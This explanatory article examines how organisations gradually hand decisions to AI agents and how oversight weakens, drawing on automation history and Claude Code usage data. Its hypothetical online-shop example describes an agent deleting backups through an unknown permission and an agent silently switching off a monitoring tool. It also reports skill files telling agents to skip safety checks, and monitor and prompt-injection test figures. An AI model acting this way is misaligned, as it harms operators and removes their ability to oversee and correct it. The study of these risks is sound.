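# Gradual delegation of decisions to AI systems, and accidents from functions nobody understood

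## What does it mean to delegate decisions gradually, and what is obscure functionality?

An organisation delegates decisions gradually when it gives an AI system, in small steps, the authority to make or carry out decisions that people made before. This raises a safety problem because people can hand over authority faster than they learn what the system does. An obscure functionality is something a system does, or can do, that the people relying on it do not know about or cannot explain. If it leads to harm that none of the designers, operators or users intended, the harm is an accident.

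Most of the current concern is about AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or changing files. They are usually built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. The field has no standard definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two companies' descriptions in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI describes systems that independently accomplish tasks for the user, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and its own use of tools. A program that calls a single tool can be called an agent, and so can one that pursues a long objective by itself, so a buyer can learn little from the word about how much authority the system will have.

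### One team, five steps

A hypothetical software team that runs an online shop might delegate decisions to an AI agent in five steps. At step one, the agent reads the code and suggests changes, and a programmer types in the ones she likes. At step two, the agent makes the changes itself, but she must approve every action, such as editing a file, running a test or installing a package. After some weeks she has approved nearly everything, so the team moves to step three, where the agent asks only before risky actions such as accessing the customer database. At step four, it stops asking, and a programmer watches a running log and can press a button to stop it. At step five, the agent works overnight with nobody watching and leaves a summary that the team may or may not read in the morning.

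At step two the team has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it takes effect. Step three requires approval only for risky actions, so somebody has to decide which actions count as risky. If the team writes the list, it still makes that decision, but in advance. If the agent sorts its own actions, the team has delegated the decision about when to ask for approval, which is easy to miss. Step four puts a human on the loop, meaning that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.

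None of these arrangements guarantees human oversight, which is a person's ability to watch, understand, correct or stop a system. A programmer assigned to approve code changes in a language she cannot read is in the loop but cannot oversee the changes. Users may also be unsure of their role. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

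Suppose that at step two the team gave the agent an access key for reading server logs. The key also permits deleting storage volumes, but nobody on the team knows this because a former colleague created it for another purpose. The agent has no reason to delete a volume until step five, when the disks fill up one night. It then removes several volumes that look unused, and the shop loses its backups. The obscure functionality in this accident was the key's permission to delete volumes. It could equally have been in the language model, whose behaviour even its developers cannot fully explain. The definition also covers functions that people know about and rely on without knowing why they work.

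The agent had the right to delete volumes from step two onwards. If the disks had filled up then, the programmer would have seen a deletion request on her screen, and she might have refused it and investigated why the agent could make it. Dropping the approvals removed the check through which somebody would probably have discovered this existing function.

### Ten levels and four functions

Engineers needed words for such in-between arrangements long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Deep diving put lives at risk and nobody could yet build a robot to do the job alone, so the practical designs divided the work between an operator and a computer. The report proposed a scale of ten levels for this division. According to *Modeling Human–System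 Interaction*, a later book on the subject, Sheridan and Verplank meant the scale to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The table gives the levels in the condensed form that most later writers use, with the software team's steps beside them.

| Level | What the computer does | The software team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help: the person decides and acts | Before the agent arrived |
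| 2 | Offers the full set of options | |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Step one, if the agent lists several fixes |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Step one, if it proposes a single fix |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Step two, and risky actions at step three |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Step four, if the agent announces each action and waits |
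| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Step four with a running log, and other actions at step three |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Step five, if the team can call up the log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Step five, if the agent chooses what goes into the summary |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | Step five with no report and no way to intervene |

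From level 7 to level 9, the machine acts without permission, and less information reaches the person at each step. A team that lets its agent write the morning summary has arguably reached level 9, though the team may think of the summary as a safeguard.

Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but *Modeling Human–System Interaction* points out that the 1978 report was never meant to. A bigger limitation is that the scale assigns one number to a whole system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and acting.

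The software team at step two illustrates this. The agent decides which files and logs to open and works out by itself what has gone wrong, so information gathering and analysis are already highly automated. It then proposes one fix and waits for approval before acting. "Level 5" describes only this last part. The programmer judges the proposal on evidence that the agent selected, so her approval depends on two functions the team handed over earlier, perhaps without thinking of them as decisions.

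Other systems divide the work differently. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, describes MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. The doctor did most of the information gathering, supplying laboratory results and answering questions about allergies. MYCIN then applied more than 200 rules to identify the likely organisms and recommend a therapy, but treating the patient remained the doctor's job. Calling MYCIN "automated", or rating its automation with a single number, would reveal little about this division of work.

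Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it. The programmer at step four is left with the kind of job that the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already described, one with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

### Misuse, conflicting goals and accidents

The online shop can be harmed in three ways. The first is misuse, where a person intends to do wrong. For example, a dishonest employee might tell the agent to copy the customer records so that he can sell them. In the second, the AI system pursues a goal against its operators. The agent might switch off a monitoring tool that keeps blocking its changes, without logging it. The third is an accident, such as the lost backups, where nobody intended harm and the agent was doing its assigned job.

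These categories overlap. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nobody intended the bankruptcy, so it counts as an accident, but the factory also followed a goal that its owner did not really hold. The agent that deletes backups to free disk space is similarly hard to classify. The answer depends on whether it would still have deleted them if it had been given the information that the team needed those volumes, which is hard to determine for people who cannot explain the system's behaviour. Misuse also overlaps with accidents, because an intruder who finds the forgotten access key can deliberately do what the agent did by mistake.

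### Wiener and Weizenbaum

Wiener's larger argument was that machines act faster than people do, so even if such machines are understandable in principle, people may not understand how they performed a task until long after it is finished. Criticism of a machine, he wrote, "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He also rejected the view that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it, pointing to checkers (draughts) programs that learned from their own games and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

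A stop button does not solve this, because an operator also needs to know when to press it. Wiener compared this with ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand up because his body sends no reliable report of its position. The human on the loop at step four may similarly have full power to intervene but no timely sign that he should. Wiener concluded that people's understanding of a machine has to keep pace with its performance, and that where they cannot interfere in time, they should be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. His evidence, a few game-playing programs and several fables, was thin by later standards, and he was reasoning about what faster machines would do, but his argument depends only on the difference in speed between people and machines.

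Twelve years later Joseph Weizenbaum, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, said that Wiener's prediction had come true. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) distinguished two kinds of program. Some were based on an explicit theory, so a user who doubted an answer from the mathematics program Mathlab was, programming errors aside, disagreeing with the mathematics. Others, including target selection systems in the Vietnam War and Pentagon war games, were patchworks of techniques that teams had put together over many years. By the time such a system came into use, most of its original programmers had left and no person or small team could understand how it worked.

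Weizenbaum concluded that decisions now followed "rules and criteria no one knows explicitly", and that those rules had become almost impossible to change, because anyone who altered a system without understanding it was likely to break it. He added that responsibility disappears, because "what the machine says" has no author in the way a text does. When his father settled an argument by saying "it is written", Weizenbaum could read the text, imagine its author and disagree. Nobody has such grounds to contest what a machine says.

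The essay asserts more than it documents. The only accident it dates happened on 11 September 1971, when an error in the program of a satellite system destroyed 117 high-altitude weather balloons whose instruments it monitored, all at once. Weizenbaum does not suggest that the program was too complex to understand. About military systems, he could say only that censorship hid the cases. *The Limits of Computation*, a study of Weizenbaum and ELIZA, quotes his view that even huge systems can remain comprehensible if they are models of robust theories. Rosenberg wrote in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a 1980 MIT thesis to which Weizenbaum contributed, that the less comprehensible a system is, the more its users have to take it on trust.

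Weizenbaum went further in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may sometimes reach correct ones, but that "they ought not be given such tasks" because they would always decide on bases that no human being should accept.

### Moor's reply

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, answered that nobody could know this in advance. He held that people can find out empirically how well a computer can perform any intellectual task, and that for most tasks the answer was still open. Weizenbaum had called computers outsiders to human affairs. Moor replied that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence, since a visiting physician may treat a community's illnesses better than any of its members.

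He proposed two sorts of evidence. The record of right and wrong decisions counts where the standards are clear, as in betting on horses. Justifications matter more when the standards are fuzzy, as in grading essays or sentencing offenders. MYCIN had shown that a program could offer some justification by explaining how it had reached a conclusion, and in a preliminary evaluation experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

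Moor distinguished the ability to make a decision from the power to make it, which comes from authority and position, and he wrote that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control". In the software team's case, each step gives the agent more power without changing its ability. But Moor also rejected three blanket rules that would forbid computers to make decisions that people want to make, that people make better, or that people cannot override. To argue against the last rule, he imagined computer-driven cars that saved many lives but had far more accidents whenever a passenger took over. He argued that there would then be a persuasive moral reason to remove the override. The only decision he reserved for people in every case was the choice of basic goals and values.

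His reply leaves part of the dispute unresolved. Weizenbaum had granted that a computer might decide correctly, so proof of competence alone would not have satisfied him. Moor thought that good enough performance could justify confidence without anyone looking inside the program, though he conceded that a program that generally performs well may contain hidden bugs. That concession matters a lot for obscure functionality. The shop's agent had a spotless record through four steps, but the record held no information about a deletion right the agent had never used. A track record is evidence about the conditions the system has worked under, and every further step of delegation changes those conditions.

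Moor wrote that people have a continuing responsibility, beyond one test at the outset, to ask what a computer's competence is, how it has been demonstrated, and why a computer rather than a person should make the decision. He expected strong pressures, including economic incentives, to stop them from asking.

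## Why do people hand over decisions step by step, and how far has it gone?

People hand over decisions step by step because each step saves time or money immediately, while the risk it adds is hard to see. The process has gone furthest in programming. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began making an automated check the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, in place of a person's approval. There is much less evidence about other kinds of work, and most of the figures come from Anthropic, which earns money when people use its agents more.

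### Why each step looks reasonable

Suppose the online shop's agent asks for approval 200 times a day. At 15 seconds a request, the programmer spends 50 minutes answering, and the agent sits idle whenever she leaves her desk. If the team drops the approvals, it gets that time back the same day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, among business customers, people who use the automated check submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes ready for review. The check may not have caused the increase, because the most productive programmers may have been the first to switch.

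Each harmless request also makes the next one look safer. The people who delegate the most seem content with the result. Anthropic (2026) linked a survey to usage data and found that people who use Claude in the most automated way are the most optimistic about their pay, job security and sense of meaning at work. People with that outlook have little reason to stop delegating more.

Employers often make the choice for the people doing the work. Garner Health, one of Anthropic's customers, made the automated check the default for all 550 employees through a central setting. At Gusto, another customer, engineers were so tired of approval requests that they were starting to bypass permission checks entirely, and the company adopted the automated check to stop this. Competition also pushes companies to delegate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's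 view that a laboratory that paused alone would only change who leads. A software firm that insists on approving every action while its competitors don't faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

A step becomes hard to undo once people have reorganised their work around it. Nuro, another customer, runs research agents overnight so that code changes are ready for review in the morning. To approve each action again, it would have to pay people to stay up or leave the agents idle until morning. The creator of Claude Code said that his own team had long used only the automated check and could not imagine approving actions by hand again, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*. He was promoting the product, but his remark is what one would expect from a team that has built its routine around uninterrupted work.

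Delegating some steps also puts more pressure on the human checks that remain. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside the company. Under Amdahl's law, when one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts limit the pace of the whole. That makes human review the obvious next step to delegate.

The total risk can grow without anyone choosing it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the shop's agent takes 10,000 actions a month, and one in 1,000 would cause harm if nothing stopped it. The team has three checks: the programmer's approval, a test run and a colleague's review. Each misses one harmful action in ten, independently of the others.

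| Checks left | Harmful actions that get through | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.01 a month | About eight years |
| Two | 0.1 a month | Ten months |
| One | 1 a month | One month |
| None | 10 a month | Three days |

When the team drops the first check, it can point to the two that remain. Three months later there is a 74% chance that it has seen no accident, so whoever proposes dropping the second check can probably cite a clean record. That person weighs the time saved against what looks like a very small risk. The team can go from one accident in eight years to one every three days without anyone having to approve the whole increase at once. Real checks are rarely independent, since a colleague may approve whatever passed the tests with little scrutiny, so a real team would probably start with a higher accident rate.

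This kind of drift can be avoided. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability. The shop could decide in advance that no agent may delete stored data without approval, however good its record. But whoever sets such a limit needs to see all the steps, which are taken by different people. The vendor chooses the default, an administrator changes it for the company, and a programmer adds exceptions on her own computer.

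### What a clean record can prove

Suppose an agent has completed *n* independent runs without a failure, and each run had the same unknown probability *p* of failing. The chance of a completely clean record is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.3%. If the agent failed 0.3% of the time, one team in twenty would see 1,000 clean runs, and 100,000 decisions would include about 300 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the team can't establish that from the record alone. To lower the bound to one failure in 100,000, the team would need 300,000 clean runs. At 200 actions a day, it would collect 1,000 in five days and 300,000 in about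 four years.

The runs also have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code against prompt injection, in which hostile text in a web page or file tries to redirect an agent. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models protected by the automated check. If all 720 were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.4%. But ten attempts at the same scenario have a lot in common. If each scenario counts only once, the sample size is 72 and the bound rises to about 4%. Neither figure covers an attacker who adapts to the defence, because the testers had optimised their attacks against an older model.

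A run also counts as clean if it fails and nobody notices, as when the shop's agent corrupts a rarely used file. And a record built up while the programmer approves the agent's work measures how well the two perform together. It doesn't put a bound on how often the agent would fail alone, which the team needs to know before it stops requiring her approval.

Even a correct bound applies only while the work stays the same. If an agent has repaired code 1,000 times without trouble, those repairs don't count toward *n* when it first takes charge of a live system. Agents' work is also changing quickly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Over those months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, such as deploying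 it or monitoring systems, rose from 14% to 21%.

A new model version has the same effect, because the old runs measured the failure rate of a different model. In March, the automated check ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.6, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). By August, Anthropic was reporting tests on Opus 5. Its report also compared Claude Code with OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, and Anthropic noted in a footnote that OpenAI had updated its own automated reviewer a week earlier, which could change the results. An old record is still some evidence about a new version, since successive versions probably share many strengths and faults, but it no longer supports the 3/*n* calculation.

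### How people supervise Claude Code

The most detailed evidence on gradual delegation is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The company analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code, where it can follow whole sessions, and from the interface customers use to run their own agents, where it sees only individual uses of a tool. Claude classified many of the interactions, for example by judging whether a person was involved, because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them.

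New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic attributes this gradual rise to growing trust, though it notes that some users may be changing a default they never liked. People who distrust the agent may also give up long before their 750th session, which could raise the share even if no individual user changed their habits.

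Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how users oversee the agent, not necessarily a loss of oversight. On this interpretation, beginners approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms used earlier, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

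A less reassuring interpretation is that people are supervising less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes this view, saying that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. They interrupt only 9% of turns, and if their turns contain more than about twice as many actions as a beginner's, they interrupt less often per action than beginners do.

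Claude also sorted a sample of the interruptions by their apparent reason, and the results weaken the case that users were actively monitoring the agent. By its classification, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. A programmer who stops a slow agent hasn't necessarily examined what it was doing. The interruption rate therefore can't show which reading is right. Researchers would need to know how many harmful actions each group of users caught and missed.

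Humans are less involved when customers' own agents do harder work. They were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic treats these estimates as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The company's explanation is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Mistakes in a complex task are probably also harder to spot afterwards.

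The agent does some of the supervising itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. This is useful, but it means the agent decides when to consult a person. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, that is still about 8,000 actions.

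Anthropic also argues that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Outside the company, the longest turns nearly doubled between October and January, from under 25 minutes to over 45, then shortened somewhat from mid-January. The increase was smooth, without a jump at each new model, which suggests that users' habits mattered as well as the models' ability. A doubled success rate is a good reason to give an agent more work, but it is weak evidence about the rare, serious failures that the case for removing a check depends on.

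### An automated check replaces approval

In March 2026 Claude Code still asked for approval before every file change and every command by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* said that users accepted 93% of these requests. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, was an option on Team plans, and an administrator had to permit it.

By August Anthropic put the figure at 97%. A careful programmer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, so this doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. Anthropic infers inattention by comparing this figure with how users treated Claude's plans, 39% of which they rejected. Users may have rejected plans over taste as well as safety, but they clearly paid attention to them. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions found a similar split, with people making about 70% of the planning decisions and only 20% of the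 decisions about how to carry out the plan.

Many users had already removed the approvals themselves. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. For 43% of users, the rule permitted any program in a language such as Python. According to Anthropic, this is practically the same as permitting any command, since a Python program can do almost anything on the computer. Some users who wrote such a rule probably thought they had allowed something much narrower, which makes the rest of the permission an obscure functionality.

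On 14 August Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. On 22 October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on the same plans the following week. Its documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists the automated check as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

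Anthropic says it made the change partly on safety grounds. It cites an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the automated check caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did, and a review of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In that review, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those under the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and an AI model graded the harm. Both comparisons also measure the automated check against careless human approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

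Defaults matter because most people never change them. In August the default switched to less oversight, so programmers who want more now have to change a setting. Unlike the usual drift, this was a deliberate decision backed by months of testing. Anthropic could test how well the check recognises a dangerous command, but it couldn't know what each customer had connected to the agent, or that one online shop had a forgotten access key.

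### Instructions that tell agents not to ask

A team can also lose a check without changing any setting. Many agents load "skills", packages of written instructions for a particular kind of task, which programmers freely copy from one another. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, examined 1.53 million English-language skills from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They looked for instructions that reduce human control, such as telling the agent to proceed without asking, skip a safety check or keep working where it would otherwise stop.

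About 5.8% of the skills contained at least one such instruction to loosen oversight, while 16.9% contained an instruction that tightened it. But 70.1% of the loosening instructions applied unconditionally, rather than only in limited settings such as automated tests. Skills that install software or run commands with administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of loosening oversight, compared with other skills that had a similar amount of text about oversight, and they didn't compensate with more safeguards elsewhere.

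The people who write these instructions mostly seem to want an uninterrupted workflow, which isn't malicious. Problems arise when other people copy the file. In 93.4% of edited copies, the person who adapted the skill left its oversight instructions unchanged. The original writer may have skipped confirmations because she worked in a disposable test environment, but someone who copies her skill may run it on a live shop.

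These are among the few figures that don't come from a vendor, but they have limits. Sanko and Tian used a classifier to count the skills, and on a test set it found only 61% of the loosening instructions, so the true share is probably higher. They also measured what the files contain but not how often agents load and obey them, which matters particularly where the software enforces approval regardless of the instructions.

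### AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic has also measured delegation in its own research. In September, Raj's *AI is now building AI* reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. "Leads" is the fourth of five levels of AI involvement on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, and means that the system completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached the fifth level, full autonomy, in any area that Anthropic measured. In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, most employees said they could "fully delegate" between 0 and 20% of their work, but the two measures are too different to show a trend.

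The company built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, and outsiders can't easily check it. Such self-assessments call for caution. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. METR's criticism concerned that survey, not the later index.

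Other numbers from the September announcement show how little of this activity people can look at. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. They made more than a billion decisions in August, of which an automated monitor blocked one in 47,000. A second automated system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and roughly 50 of these reached a person, or about one for every five million decisions. Employees also supervise agents during their ordinary work, but any general judgement about what the agents are doing depends heavily on the monitors.

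### Outside software

Delegation to agents is much less common outside software engineering. In Anthropic's February study, software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls by customers' agents, and no other field, such as customer service, sales or finance, accounted for more than a few per cent. Some calls retrieved patients' medical records or traded cryptocurrency with little human direction, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

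In spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups study roughly 250,000 ordinary conversations with a chatbot. One of them, the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford University, found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning tasks that affect others or are hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. Consequential tasks were most common when people sought professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions.

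In nearly three-quarters of the conversations, however, people set the direction, and they usually adapted what Claude wrote. Someone who asks whether to sign a lease has delegated much of the analysis but still makes the decision. The Stanford group chose its own questions and was free to publish unwelcome results, but it depended on Anthropic's data and on Claude's classifications, which nobody could check by reading the original conversations.

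Anthropic suggests that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance than in programming. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, while checking a legal argument may take as much expertise as writing it. But work that is hard to check could also be delegated faster. A law firm that rarely has time to check an agent's contracts will find few errors in them, so the agent's record will seem as clean as that of a programmer's agent.

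## Why does human oversight weaken as systems improve?

As a system becomes more reliable, its supervisors have fewer mistakes to find and do less of the work themselves. As a result, they pay less attention, trust the output more and lose track of what the system is doing. Over time they may also lose the skill to do the job without it, though two studies of the same medical procedure reached conflicting results on this.

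### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), concerns process plants, such as chemical works, where operators had begun to watch automatic controllers instead of running the process by hand. Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves them the tasks he can't work out how to automate. The operators are left to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

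Taking over from an automatic controller requires practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years watching a controller may have become a beginner again. Operators also take over when something unusual is happening, which is when they need more skill than usual.

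Operators also need to know how the plant behaves in general. They learn this by controlling the plant and seeing the results, and they recall the knowledge less easily if they rarely use it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on former manual operators, and that the next generation would have no chance to acquire the same skills.

Finally, operators need to know the current state of the plant. Those who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A person who has to step in suddenly has no time for this and must act on very little information.

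Bainbridge cited laboratory work by Mackworth to argue that even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

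A more basic problem is that the designer installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asked the operator to judge those decisions. The computer may weigh more factors, and faster, than a person can follow, so the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since it is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to check a decision if it wasn't good enough to make it.

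A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the online shop's agent restarts a failing payment service every night for a month. The morning summary shows that the shop stayed open, so the programmer learns of the fault only when restarting no longer works. By then the problem is harder to fix than it was a month earlier, and she hasn't looked at the payment code since the agent took it over.

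Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice. Her paper relies mostly on reasoning and has few measurements, and not all of it applies to AI agents. She was thinking of processes that are dangerous or expensive to stop, such as an aircraft in flight, and she accepted that a system should shut itself down where that is easy and cheap. A team can usually pause a coding agent with little disruption. But pausing it doesn't restore a deleted volume, and the programmer still has to work out what happened.

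### Falling vigilance

Approving an agent's actions differs from watching a dial because each request requires a response. Anthropic tested whether people still pay attention when they have to respond. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

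Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, caught the dangerous command. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, and the setting was artificial. The testers had no customers, code or job at risk, so they had less reason to read each request than a programmer working on a live shop. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. It's hard to say which effect was larger, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of what people catch in their own work, though 910 people did approve a clearly dangerous command.

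The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than it looks, because each tester saw only one planted command. The figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people as they tired. Testers who clicked through requests quickly would have reached their fiftieth request sooner, so unless the vendor assigned the timing at random, the late group may have contained more careless people from the start.

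The experiment also doesn't show whether a system's reliability affects how closely people watch it, because all the testers supervised the same kind of system. To test this, researchers would have to give one group an agent that often makes mistakes and another group one that rarely does, then plant the same command in both. If Bainbridge's argument is right, the second group would miss the command more often.

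### Automation bias

Even an alert supervisor can accept a wrong answer because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that professional pilots in flight simulators failed to act on problems that the automated system had missed, or followed its faulty prompts without cross-checking. They went wrong about 55% of the time in scenarios where they could have checked the correct information. That rate is high for trained professionals, but it needs to be compared with the rate for pilots who flew the same scenarios without the automation, since some of them would have made mistakes too.

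Trusting a reliable system is often sensible, which makes this bias hard to remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop's agent gives a yes-or-no answer on whether each order is fraudulent. The programmer is wrong once in 100 orders when she judges them alone, and her mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. If the agent is wrong once in ten orders, she is right in about 92% of their disagreements and should overrule it. If the agent is wrong once in 1,000, it is right in about 91% of their disagreements. She will then usually do better by deferring to the agent, but if she always defers, she catches none of its errors. This example illustrates Bainbridge's impossible task. To be useful, the programmer needs evidence that the agent lacks, or a way to recognise the cases in which it tends to fail.

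People who supervise agents often rely on weaker signs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. Approval requests also encourage anchoring, the tendency to agree with an answer seen before forming one's own. The programmer at step two, for example, always sees the agent's proposal first.

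### Loss of situation awareness

Situation awareness means perceiving and understanding the relevant state of whatever a person is controlling. It depends on up-to-date knowledge, so even a highly skilled supervisor can lose it within a shift.

Researchers can study how oversight weakens by tracking where people look. In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to search for growths, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes moved less when the software was helping them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, take this as a sign of over-dependence. It could also mean the marks made the search more efficient. Eye tracking records where a doctor looked but doesn't measure how well she understood what was on the screen.

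Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which developers became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and had trouble finding and fixing even simple faults. An agent also produces more material than its user can read as it reasons, chooses tools, revises its plan and exchanges messages with other components, and some of that material disappears as the work goes on. In practice, the user may be unable to answer even a simple question, such as why the agent chose a certain tool.

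A plant operator needed 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the process, but the plant changed only as fast as its physical processes allowed. If an AI agent takes ten actions a minute, a plausible speed, it will take another 150 to 300 while a programmer spends the same time catching up. She can pause the agent first, but only if she already suspects that something is wrong.

### Skill loss

The best-known evidence that AI assistance erodes skill comes from a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres, published by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths. For a separate trial, the software was set to run automatically on some days and not on others, so the doctors still did some examinations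 without it.

The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI was introduced. The share in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

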